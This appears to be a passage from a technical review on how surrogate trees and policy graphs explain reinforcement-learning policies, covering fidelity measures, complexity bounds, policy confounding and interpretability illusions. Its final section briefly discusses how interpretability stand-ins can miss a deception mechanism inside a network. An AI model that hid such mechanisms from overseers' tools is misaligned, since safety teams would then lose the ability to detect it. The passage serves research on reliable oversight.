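*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* defines fidelity only relative to a specified distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. A fidelity figure for a policy therefore needs a description of how the researchers collected the test states. Dmitruka and Freivalds, for example, recorded only states in which at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. This focuses the test on decisions that matter, but the 78.3% figure doesn't apply when every line is below that threshold.

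The test states should also come from episodes not used for fitting. Consecutive steps of an episode are often nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training states into the test set. The sharp fall in agreement on Space Invaders with random repeats suggests that even new episodes can be too similar to the old ones.

### Rare states that matter

A surrogate can be wrong in every dangerous situation and still have high fidelity. If five steps in an episode of 1,000 are critical and the surrogate gets only those five wrong, its fidelity is 99.5%. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that a surrogate may agree with its teacher overall but fail in rare cases that are critical for safety. Return can also fail to reflect such moments. In one of their test episodes, the tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

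Enlarging a random sample is an inefficient way to test critical states. If one state in 1,000 is critical, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of containing none. It is better to collect critical states deliberately and report agreement on them separately. If the surrogate matches the policy in all of about 300 independent critical states, one can conclude with 95% confidence that it disagrees in fewer than 1% of such states.

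It is hard to decide which states are critical. VIPER's training weights are one guide, but they will be low for dangers the policy hasn't learned to detect. A criterion defined independently of the policy, such as how close a line is to its limit or a pole is to falling, avoids this problem.

Researchers can also search for unusual situations in which to test a surrogate. Altmann and colleagues argue that return mainly reflects behaviour under training conditions and gives little information about edge cases. They search for starting positions that show people varied behaviour, and these positions could also serve as a test set for a surrogate.

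### What a report of fidelity should state

- Which model the researchers scored, and how large it is. The scores that Qian and colleagues report belong to the full trees, so readers don't know how faithful the shortened printed versions are.
- Which policy visited the test states, how many there were, and whether they came from new episodes.
- The agreement that the most common action alone would reach, and the surrogate's agreement for each action separately.
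- Whether the comparison used the original's most likely action or a random draw. For continuous actions, the error should come with the range of the actions or with R².
- The raw returns of both policies, with their spread and the number of episodes.
- The agreement on critical states, with their number and the rule for choosing them.

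## What is lost when the explanation is simpler than the policy?

People can read a surrogate because it is simpler than the policy, but a simple model can still match a complicated one exactly on the inputs that occur. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) tries to prove that simplifying must lose something, for any AI model and any explanation of it. The main theorem holds but is weaker than it seems, and some of the others fail because such exact matches are possible.

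### The shortest exact description

Rao measures the simplicity of a function f by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that returns f(x) for every possible input x. A policy that always pushes towards the lean has a very short program. If a separate coin toss decided the action for each of a million inputs, the shortest program would almost certainly be about a million bits long, because nothing much shorter than the full list of actions would reproduce the policy.

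The central theorem is that an explanation g with K(g) < K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, but it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible. Rao's version of the theorem allows for a small constant.

This is correct, but it guarantees very little. The theorem would hold even if the explanation were wrong in only one of BipedalWalker's 10²⁴ cells, which the robot might never encounter. Rao adds that the worst error must be at least as large as the smallest possible change in the model's output. If the model chooses between two actions, the explanation must therefore pick the wrong one for at least one input. If the output is a torque, which can change by any amount, the smallest possible change is zero, so the theorem gives no minimum error.

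For outputs that are amounts, Rao gives another bound, which depends on the number of inputs. It applies to *Lipschitz* functions, whose output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If there are d inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the simplest explanation that stays within δ of the model everywhere has a complexity of

κ(δ) = O((L/δ)^d × log(L/δ))

The proof divides every axis into m intervals and stores the model's output at the centre of each cell. Every point in a cell is within √d/(2m) of the centre, so the error is at most L√d/(2m). With L = 1 and a maximum error of δ = 0.1, two inputs require 8 intervals per axis, or 64 stored values. Four inputs require 10,000 values, and eight require about 2.6 billion.

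Rao's proof shows that a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs is enough for a reasonably accurate explanation. Rao concludes that any such explanation must grow this fast, but a shorter one may exist. Rao also claims a matching lower bound for every Lipschitz function, but a constant function is a counterexample, because it is Lipschitz for any L and a one-line program computes it exactly. The proof of the lower bound assumes that a short program can only divide the inputs into a limited number of regions, with one fixed output in each. But "add x₁ and x₂" is a short program with infinitely many different outputs.

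Some functions do need exponentially long explanations, though. If we divide each axis into four, we can put either a bump or a dent of height 0.125 in the middle of every cell, the largest height L = 1 allows. Two such functions that differ in some cell are 0.25 apart at its centre, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^(4^d) of these functions, so most of them need about 4^d bits. That is 65,536 bits for eight inputs and about 3 × 10¹⁴ for 24. A trained policy is unlikely to be this irregular, but we can't tell how irregular it is from the number of inputs alone.

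### Why some simplification is free

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to the Kolmogorov complexity of its policy. The cart-pole network's 4,610 weights take up 147,520 bits at 32 bits per weight. If the network chose the same push as a four-weight linear rule in every state, the linear rule would explain the policy perfectly, and the network's extra weights would add nothing to the policy.

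The training process also limits the complexity of a trained policy. If training is exactly repeatable, a program that contains the training code, the simulator and the random seed can recompute the weights and then the actions. K(f) can't exceed the length of that program, even if the network has billions of weights.

The same example shows that a short description can be useless to a reader. "Train this network in this simulator with seed 7" describes the policy exactly but doesn't help anyone predict a single push. Rao treats Kolmogorov complexity as the least mental effort needed to understand a function, which seems wrong in this case. A tree with 1,000 leaves may well be longer than the training program and still be easier to follow. There is also no general way to check whether a given tree is below the threshold in Rao's theorem, because no algorithm can compute K(f) for every f.

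### A simple model can be exact on the visited states

Rao also claims, wrongly, that an explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero even if the average covers only some of the inputs. If the average covers a single visited state, in which the policy pushes left, the rule "always push left" has no error, however complicated the policy is elsewhere.

The last step of the proof is mistaken. Rao constructs a second model, possibly with a short program, that agrees with the original on the visited inputs and follows a simple rule on all the others. Rao then argues that adding corrections for the unvisited inputs would give a description of the original shorter than its shortest one, a contradiction. But the corrections may be as long as the original program, since they have to contain everything the simple rule left out. There is therefore no contradiction, and the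 theorem that a perfect explanation must be as complex as the model holds only if "perfect" means correct on every possible input.

A later theorem by Rao fits the counterexample better. For Lipschitz models, it replaces the number of inputs in the exponent with the dimension of the set of inputs that occur. If a model has 1,000 inputs but its data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10. This is encouraging for policies, since the states an agent can reach often seem to lie on a low-dimensional surface.

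A surrogate that matches the policy exactly on the visited states can lose information only about how the policy behaves in other states. For the cart-pole controller whose episodes always started from a similar position, a surrogate could match every push and still give no grounds for predicting behaviour in new situations, such as a start near the end of the track. This loss is serious only if the reader needs to know about those situations.

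### Errors that come from the surrogate's form

A surrogate can also make errors because its form doesn't suit the policy, even if the policy is as simple as the Pong rule that compares two heights. For example, a policy with two inputs between 0 and 1 might go right if x₁ > x₂ and left otherwise, so the diagonal of a square separates the two actions. A decision tree can approximate this boundary with 2n leaves by dividing the square into n vertical strips and cutting each strip horizontally where the diagonal crosses its middle.

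In each strip, the tree gets two small triangles wrong, one on each side of the middle. Their short sides are 1/(2n) long, so each has an area of 1/(8n²). The n strips contain 2n triangles, and the total error is

2n × 1/(8n²) = 1/(4n)

The tree needs 50 leaves (n = 25) to agree with the policy over 99% of the square, and 500 leaves to agree over 99.9%. A linear rule that checks whether x₁ − x₂ is positive matches the policy exactly.

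With more inputs, the tree grows much faster. The table applies the same method to policies that compare the last input with the average of the others, using columns instead of strips:

| Inputs | Policy goes left if | Columns | Leaves for 99% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x₂ > x₁ | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | x₃ > (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 17 × 17 | 578 |
| 4 | x₄ > (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3 | 14 × 14 × 14 | 5,488 |

This resembles the exponential growth in Rao's bound, but here the growth comes from using a tree, since a linear rule needs only one more weight for each added input.

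The 1% error may also matter more than it appears, because all of it lies close to the diagonal. Suppose the agent's task is to keep x₁ and x₂ equal, and it always keeps them within 0.01 of each other. If its states are spread evenly over that band, the 50-leaf tree is wrong in 37.5% of them, because its strips are 0.04 wide and inside each strip it compares x₂ with the middle of the strip instead of with x₁. A controller that balances something may spend most of its time near a border like this diagonal.

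### What else a surrogate leaves out

A small tree can easily miss rare exceptions because it has few leaves. In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) trained agents to drive along a straight road with a wall at each end. A tree with 200 leaves showed that one agent sped up towards the right-hand wall in a small, isolated region of states. A crash was unavoidable there, and the agent earned reward for speed until it crashed. A much smaller tree would probably have merged this region with its surroundings.

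A simplified explanation can hide a rare decision that is the whole point of the policy. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example in which an agent earns reward only by going up at a green light, which appears 5% of the time. The agent always goes left at yellow and chooses at random between left, down and right at red. One simplified model merges green with yellow, and another merges yellow with red. The first leaves less uncertainty about the agent's next action on average, because it keeps the random behaviour at red separate. Choosing between the models by that average would therefore favour the one that can't represent the only rewarded decision.

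A simpler explanation can also lose the policy's randomness. At the red light, the agent picks one of three actions at random, but a tree leaf normally keeps only the most common action, so it would show one fixed action. A leaf can also hide a near-tie, where the policy only slightly prefers one action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found a real case in Overcooked, where one trained cook switched between two pots in no particular order. A leaf covering that decision would show a preference for one pot.

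Printing the percentage for each action in a leaf helps only partly. A leaf that shows "left 50%, right 50%" could mean that the policy chooses at random in every state, or that it always goes left in half of the states and always right in the others. In the second case, anyone who knows the state can predict the action with certainty.

A surrogate that takes only the current observation as input loses the policy's memory. Nishimori, Koyamada and Ishii (2023) used a task called Heaven/Hell in *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents*. An agent walks to a fork and must turn towards a reward and away from a penalty, but it can observe which side the reward is on only at the start. The observation at the fork is the same whichever side the reward is on, so a surrogate without memory can match a successful policy in only half of the episodes. In their experiments,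 a learner without memory did no better than chance.

Nishimori and colleagues gave their agent a small memory with a fixed number of possible states, and drew a graph in which each node pairs an observation with a memory state. The graph for Heaven/Hell showed that the agent kept the reward's location in memory until the fork, and that it wasted a step at the start whenever the reward was on the right.

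In the second task, the agent chooses between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. It can listen first, but what it hears is wrong 15% of the time. The graph showed that the agent listens until it has heard the tiger behind the same door at least twice in a row, then opens the other one. This is sensible because the reward is 0.1 for the right door and −1 for the tiger's, so opening a door after hearing the tiger once would lose 0.065 on average. After two matching sounds, the agent is right 97% of the time and gains about 0.067 on average, before subtracting the small penalty for listening.

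The graphs were readable because the memory had only two possible states in the first task and ten in the second. Saulières reports that a few memory states have also been enough to represent the policy in some other environments. But Nishimori and colleagues expect their approach to become difficult when the memory is continuous or high-dimensional, as it usually is in recurrent networks.

A surrogate that predicts only the next action leaves out that action's expected consequences. A tree may show that a lander fires its engine below a certain height without showing whether it then lands safely. Bewley and Lawry's TripleTree adds this information. Each leaf stores an action, the expected future reward, the average change in the state, and the probability of moving to each other leaf. The method chooses the tree's tests by a weighted sum of how much they improve the first three predictions.

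A 450-leaf tree built from the best-performing Lunar Lander policy in a public collection showed that the policy treats left and right differently, although the task is symmetric. When the craft approached from the right, it took a wider route and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. It straightened up smoothly when tilted one way but tended to overshoot when tilted the other. These differences would have been much harder to notice in a list of engine thresholds.

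Including the extra information can make a tree's action predictions less accurate, because tests that improve the other predictions use up leaves. On the road task, trees that weighted all three predictions equally were less accurate at predicting actions than trees built only for that, especially at around 50 to 100 leaves. With more leaves, the difference almost vanished.

A surrogate fitted to a policy's outputs contains no information about how the network computes them. Bewley and Lawry acknowledge that studying an agent only from the outside is inherently limited.

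Readers of a surrogate tree can easily forget that the policy may use features the tree leaves out. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) explains a decision by the path it takes through a surrogate tree. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, one path tests only for unexplored rooms, and the paper infers that the agent is choosing to ignore visible rubble. But the network may still have used the rubble, just as the Pong network may have used the opponent's paddle. The paper notes that a decision tree doesn't explicitly model causality, so finding the policy's actual reasons takes other tests.

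### Explaining one situation at a time

One response to these losses is to explain less of the policy at once. A person supervising an agent may only want to know what it will do next from the current state. Mern, Krishnan and colleagues built a method for this in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (2022, first released in 2021). Each node in its trees is an action the agent may take, and each branch leads to a possible next action, so a path from the root is a plan.

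The method builds a tree as follows:

1. Make many copies of the current state, for example 2,000. The root of the tree is the action the original policy takes there.
2. Simulate that action once for every copy. Chance events in the simulator lead the copies to different states.
3. Look up the original policy's next action for each copy, and make a node for the most common one.
4. Put the remaining copies into that node too, and add up how much reward the original policy expects to lose from these substitutions. If the loss is too large, give the next most common action its own node and try again, up to a maximum number of nodes.
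5. Repeat from step 2 for each new node, until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the node contains too few copies.

Suppose after one step the policy would choose action A for 1,400 copies, B for 560 and C for 40. If the tree allows only two branches, each of those 40 copies joins A or B, whichever has the smaller loss by the policy's estimates. Action C disappears from the explanation, which shows only two branches, each with its probability, expected reward and some example states.

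Mern and colleagues tested this on a vaccine-planning task. A disease spreads between cities, and at each step a neural network chooses a city in which to start vaccinating. After five choices, the simulation runs until nobody is infected or can still catch the disease. The score counts infections and deaths against the policy. The researchers built trees for 100 random starting states and compared them with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to points near a chosen input:

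| Policy | Average score | Loss compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | −149.8 | |
| Local trees | −152.2 | 1.6% |
| LIME | −184.2 | 23.0% |

When a local tree controls the agent, the original network still chooses every action, but only from those on the tree's next branches. The 1.6% therefore measures the loss from removing the other actions, not how well someone could run the policy from the tree alone.

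One of the trees showed that the network preferred cities where more people could still catch the disease over the most heavily infected ones. Mern and colleagues explain that this gives the vaccine time to work on more people. That is plausible, but the tree contains only average states and actions, so the reason is their interpretation.

The trees lose the most reward when chance plays a large part. In a grid world where the agent has to reach a goal, a tree lost no reward when every move succeeded, but lost 4.4% when moves succeeded 90% of the time. Reducing the maximum depth from ten to three cut that loss to 1.3%, partly because the original policy took over freely at the end of each tree, so a shorter tree had less opportunity to reduce the reward.

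Unlikely futures also get little detail. In the vaccine task, the method didn't extend any node with fewer than 250 of the 2,000 copies, so the tree stops at any node with less than a 12.5% probability of being reached. A supervisor who worries about a 5% chance of disaster would have to lower that limit and accept a larger tree, or build a separate tree from the dangerous state.

### What locality costs

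A person who wants to understand the whole policy needs many local explanations. Mern and colleagues build a new tree every time the agent reaches the end of the old one, which requires a simulator. In the vaccine test, they built one tree for each of 100 starting states, and a pattern in one tree may not appear in the others.

Rao has a seemingly more optimistic theorem, which states that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, where r is the radius of the region it covers. If r is at most δ/L, this is easy to show, because the model's output hardly changes within the region, so a single number describes it well enough. For larger regions, the proof divides the region into small pieces and has the program return the right number for each piece, but it doesn't count the bits needed to store those numbers.

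The explanations are therefore certain to be simple only when the regions are tiny. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, each region can have a radius of 0.1. Covering all possible values of eight inputs would take more than 390,000 regions, since each is smaller than a cube with sides of 0.2. The visited states may need far fewer, but the policy's complexity is now in the number of explanations rather than in each one.

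It can also be unclear what a local explanation implies about other states. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the model's output at the explained point already does. They prove that several popular methods are uninformative when the model can be arbitrarily complex. For example, the model's slope at one point is uninformative if the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, because for any values chosen at finitely many other points, some differentiable function takes those values and still matches the model's output and slope at the explained point.

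Shapley values fail in the same way for decision trees of unlimited depth, and collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't solve the problem. The explanations become informative if the reader also knows that the model is simple, for example because its slope can't change quickly or its tree is shallow. The theorems apply to models that take a list of numbers as input, and many policies are models of this kind.

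A local policy tree, which Günther and colleagues don't study, has an advantage over a slope because it contains the policy's actual choices in states the agent may soon reach. But those choices still don't rule out any behavior in states the simulation never produced.

### Graphs that connect the parts

Policy graphs are meant to show the whole policy while keeping the context of a single decision. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced abstract policy graphs, in which each node is a group of states the agent treats alike. An arrow between two nodes gives the probability of moving from one group to the other after the agent's next action.

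Their method starts with one group for each action. It then finds the yes/no feature that makes the biggest difference to the policy's expected reward within a group, and splits the group on that feature. For a feature f, the importance is

I = (q₀ − q₁) × √(p₀ × p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards when f is 0 and when it is 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of states with each value. If a feature is 1 in half of the group's states and changes the expected reward from 10 to 6, its importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Splitting stops when no feature's importance exceeds a chosen limit in absolute value. The probabilities on the arrows then come from recorded transitions.

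Topin and Veloso tested this on a manufacturing task in which the agent has to make some items before it can make others. They varied the task from 32 states to more than a billion, and the graphs grew far more slowly than the number of states. The graph also shows which features, if changed, would move a given state to another group. With data from only 10% of the states, the method correctly classified features as important or unimportant over 93% of the time.

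Grouping states loses some information about what happens later. Two states can have the same expected reward and next action but lead to different actions after that, as when two equally long routes to a goal begin with the same step. The graph also treats every state in a group as having the same future. Its predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the task was deterministic, but when the task was stochastic they became steadily less accurate the further ahead they went.

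Graphs can be much easier to read than a large decision tree. *SIA* (2026) explains agents that control communication networks by drawing graphs of limited size in which the nodes are actions. An earlier method for such agents produced decision trees with 3,200 to 5,000 nodes. Unlike those trees, the graphs show how one action leads to another over time.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to policy graphs that, like the earlier ones for Overcooked, group states by a few readable facts. A person lists goals the agent might have, called *desires*. Each desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it in those states. In Overcooked, the agent fulfils the desire to serve soup by using the serving counter while facing it with soup in hand.

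The agent's *intention* to fulfil a desire is defined here as the probability that it will eventually do so from its current state. Suppose a cook holding soup has a 60% chance of reaching the counter and otherwise never serves the soup. If the cook serves it 90% of the time after reaching the counter, the intention is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. An intention is attributed to the agent in the graph only when this number reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

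With a threshold of 0.5, the graph attributed an intention to one cook 77% of the time, and the cook fulfilled these intentions 91% of the time. For cooks in another kitchen who specialised in serving soup, it could do so only about 15% of the time. Such gaps can be useful. In one episode, the graph attributed no intention to a cook for about 80 steps, and a closer look showed that the cook was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a plate.

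High scores on these measures don't guarantee that the graph describes the policy well. In a kitchen where two cooks have to pass things over a counter, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues ran one cook's graph in place of the original policy. When the graph left out the partner's position, the pair earned no reward, compared with an average of 108 for the original. Adding what the partner was holding didn't help, but adding its position restored the full reward. Yet the intention scores were nearly the same for all versions of the graph, so they didn't reveal that an essential fact was missing.

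*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. The researchers described the car's situation by eleven facts, including its speed, whether a pedestrian was ahead and whether a traffic light was facing it. They wrote the list of desires by hand, with safe ones such as stopping for pedestrians and unsafe ones such as ignoring a stop sign. The data didn't include the colour of the traffic lights, so they treated every light as red. As a result, the graph doesn't distinguish a car that correctly drives through a green light from one that runs a red.

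## Can a surrogate choose the same actions for different reasons?

A surrogate can match a policy's actions while basing them on different inputs. Fitting only compares the surrogate's actions with the policy's, so if two features always rise and fall together in the recorded states, a surrogate tree that tests one of them can imitate a policy that uses the other. The tree then misdescribes the policy's reasons, and this error doesn't show up in its fidelity.

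### A power-grid controller and its tree

The power-grid study by Dmitruka and Freivalds looks like an example. Its 100-leaf tree matched the controller's most likely action in 78.3% of test states. The simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. Inside a substation, lines, generators and consumers connect to busbars, and moving a connection from one busbar to another changes the power's route. The controller, a neural network trained with PPO, chooses among 219 actions, most of which move connections between busbars. Its inputs include each line's load as a share of its limit, and which busbar each element connects to.

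The researchers fitted the tree only to stressed states. For each state they stored three actions, drawn at random according to the controller's probabilities. The controller and the tree then ran on 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks of simulated time:

| | Controller | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 4,530 | 5,584 |
| Mean steps before failure or the end | 3,884 | 4,728 |
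| Episodes that lasted three weeks | 37 | 59 |
| Most important single input | load on line 11 | busbar of element 8 |
| Most important group of inputs | line loads | busbar connections |

The tree's mean reward was 23.3% higher than the controller's. The last two rows come from permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the states and measures how much this affects the model. A random forest (a vote among 100 trees) fitted to the same data also depended mainly on busbar connections, so the difference isn't specific to one tree.

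Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude that the tree approximates the controller's choices using a different representation of the grid. They don't consider this a flaw in itself. Grid operators think about switching in terms of what connects to what, so they may find such a tree easier to check than a controller that responds to dozens of load values. But they warn that the tree may perform poorly when a familiar set of connections occurs with unfamiliar loads.

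The evidence for different reasons is weaker than the table suggests. The tree and the controller's top choice differ in more than a fifth of test states, so some of the contrast may come from different behaviour. Dmitruka and Freivalds also caution that permutation importance is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. Suppose inputs A and B are always equal and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A network pushes right when A + B is positive, and a tree pushes right when A is positive, so they always agree. Shuffling A changes half of the tree's actions, and shuffling B changes none. Shuffling either input changes a quarter of the network's actions. A network that uses many related inputs can therefore seem to depend little on each one. Shuffling also creates combinations that are physically impossible in a grid, such as a heavy load on a line that carries no power.

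The sampled actions add noise. If the controller gives one action a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the second will make up the majority of the three recorded labels about 35% of the time. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that these contradictory labels are why the forest matched the controller 63.3% of the time, less often than the single tree did.

The choice of states may have mattered too. Every recorded state had a heavily loaded line, so testing whether the grid was under stress couldn't improve the tree. The controller may use line loads partly to detect stress.

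### Why more of the same data does not help

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) provides a cleaner example. The Rashomon effect occurs when models make the same predictions but depend on different features. Gross and colleagues trained several networks to copy the same optimal policy, using the same data but different random starting weights. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, to find networks with exactly the same behaviour. Some of these networks still had different feature rankings.

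The rankings come from saliency, which measures how much the network's output changes when each input changes slightly. This is only one way to define a network's reasons. But Gross and colleagues also found that combining such networks can make them more robust when the environment changes. Combining them couldn't have helped if the networks had kept choosing the same actions after the change, so at least some of the differences must affect behaviour in new situations.

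The same ambiguity arises between a policy and its surrogate. In a version of Pong where the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball, "move up if the ball is above your paddle" and "move up if the opponent's paddle is above yours" give the same action in every state. Both rules have the same fidelity, and recording more states wouldn't distinguish them. CART would choose between the two tests arbitrarily, since they split the data equally well.

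In practice the features rarely match perfectly, and the states where they differ can in principle settle the question, but there may be very few of them. If two heights follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.996, tests of whether each is above its average disagree in less than 3% of states. A tree that tested the wrong height would still have a fidelity of about 97%, which most researchers would be happy with.

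### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The figure of 0.996 comes from the real Atari game. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose decisions pass through a layer of named quantities. Software first lists the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to play from these relations, and VIPER then fits a decision tree to the network.

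In Pong, the tree's path for one state tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This seemed odd, so the researchers examined the opponent's paddle, which the game programs to follow the ball's height with a short delay. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. They suggest that an agent might prefer to track the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide to where the ball is.

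The tree described only the small network, which received named relations. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game to test whether ordinary image-based agents had the same habit. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in another it stands still after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, the scores of both the image-based and the relation-based agents fell to the level of random play, although the ball was still visible.

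Saliency maps had not revealed this problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays Pong sensibly.

Making the opponent invisible is an imperfect test, because an image-based network might fail on any screen that lacks a familiar object. Making the opponent stand still is a better test, because everything remains visible and only the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball is broken. Agents trained on the normal game do badly there too. Together, the tree, the opponent's programmed movement and the two altered games are strong evidence that these agents were following the opponent's paddle.

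Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the opponent's position, and could also play against an invisible opponent. So the opponent's position wasn't necessary for good play.

Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree had no input for the paddle, so if their network also followed the paddle, the tree made the network look more sensible than it was. A surrogate limited to features that an expert finds reasonable can hide a policy's reliance on less sensible ones.

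Kohler and colleagues found the same shortcut in a short Pong program fitted to a trained network. One of the program's six tests used the opponent's height. When they replaced that height with the ball's, the program played the normal game as well as before, and its performance no longer dropped when the opponent stood still. The original test therefore caused the program's problem. But editing a surrogate doesn't repair the original network, and it can't show what the network uses.

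### How a policy creates its own correlations

In Pong, the game's programmers created the correlation. A policy can also create one by always reaching certain places in certain circumstances. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023).

Suau and colleagues' main example is a maze where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must later go to the goal of the same colour. At first it has to remember the signal. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, it can infer the signal from its position and no longer needs to remember the colour. They trained agents with PPO and then tested them in a maze with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. Performance on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as the agents settled into using these paths and could no longer choose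 the correct goal after slipping.

The formal definition compares what the policy experiences with what would happen more generally. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the policy keeps, such as the position without the colour. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of what happens next. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy visits and that share the value Φ(s). The right side covers every state with that value, visited or not. The "do" comes from the study of causation and means setting a quantity by intervention instead of waiting for it to occur.

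*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a smaller task that also shows what happens to a surrogate. A corridor has seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at position 0 and a door at position 6. The agent always starts at position 2. It observes its position and whether it has the key, and can move left or right. Under the best policy, the agent walks left to get the key, then right to the door. It always has the key from position 3 onwards, so it can stop checking for it there.

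Here are two policies that behave identically from the usual start:

- The careful policy goes right if it has the key and left if it doesn't.
- The habitual policy does the same at positions 0 to 2, but always goes right from position 3 onwards.

An episode contains nine different observations, and "go right if you have the key" gives the correct action for all of them. This test separates the actions perfectly, so CART would use it for its first split and stop with two leaves. It would produce the same tree for both policies, with 100% fidelity to each.

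This tree is a misleading explanation of the habitual policy. If the agent starts at position 6 without the key, the tree predicts that it will go left to fetch the key, but the habitual policy goes right and tries to open the door. The tree is simpler and more sensible than the policy it describes, and the recorded data could not reveal the difference.

DAgger wouldn't help either, because this surrogate follows exactly the same route as the policy and so adds no new states.

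Policy confounding could also arise in the power grid, because the controller's actions change the busbar connections. The connections in a recorded state therefore partly reflect how the controller responded to earlier loads, and a tree could use them as a record of past decisions. That might help explain why the tree and the controller depend on different inputs, but Dmitruka and Freivalds didn't test this explanation.

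Exposing the agent to more varied routes during training can make such habits less likely. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, coped with the icy maze when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. PPO coped when random actions replaced 20% of its own, although random noise could be insufficient in the key-and-door task. Suau also found that agents generalised better when training used the *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the average for what the agent takes to be its situation. This gives less weight to situations and actions that the current policy already makes common. It is only a partial remedy, because PPO normally uses advantages and still formed habits in the 2023 experiments. These methods also produce a different policy, so someone explaining an existing policy still needs to find out which habits it has.

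### What happens when the correlation breaks

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024, first released in 2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a simplified model keeps matching the original on new kinds of input. The same question applies to surrogate trees, although the paper concerns small language models, not agents, and simplifies only one part of a network, whereas a surrogate tree replaces the whole network.

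The first task was to close brackets correctly. Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. They simplified the internal vectors that control this search by projecting them onto a few dimensions, as researchers often do to plot and interpret such vectors. They then counted how often the simplified and original networks made the same prediction.

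The simplified network with only four dimensions agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers. A researcher who studied only the simplified network would have concluded that the original generalises much worse than it does. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, an eight-dimensional version failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

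This is probably because the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was usually enough on familiar sequences.

Another simplification made the network use only the earlier bracket to which it gave the most weight. This version matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it erred in the opposite direction by overstating how well the network generalises. The key-and-door tree also overstates how well its policy generalises.

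In the second task, larger networks trained on Java code predicted the next character. Simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were absent from the training data. The gap was largest when the researchers simplified a component that helps the network repeat a word from earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But there was no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than in training. Friedman and colleagues suggest that ordinary code contains other clues to the right bracket, so losing one matters less.

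These results show that a surrogate can agree almost perfectly with the original on familiar data and still make large errors elsewhere, and that these errors can make the original look better or worse than it is. They don't show how often surrogates of policies fail in new situations, or by how much.

### The proxy fidelity problem

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, face a related problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) calls it the *proxy fidelity problem*. Many current methods build a more readable stand-in for part of a network. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that represents the original's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. The stand-in that researchers study may reproduce the original's outputs through different steps and contain mechanisms that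 the original doesn't have.

Barez and colleagues worry more about the reverse error. Suppose a safety team examines a stand-in for a network, looking for a mechanism that produces deception, and finds none. The original network might still contain one, so the team can report only that it found none in the stand-in. Similarly, a policy might use an input that its surrogate never tests.

"Different reasons" can mean that the surrogate depends on different inputs from the policy, or that it processes the same inputs differently. Experiments on inputs and outputs can in principle detect the first kind of difference but not the second, because two models that agree on every possible input will respond identically to any change in the inputs. The second kind doesn't matter to a user who only wants to predict the agent's actions, but it does matter for claims about what happens inside the network.

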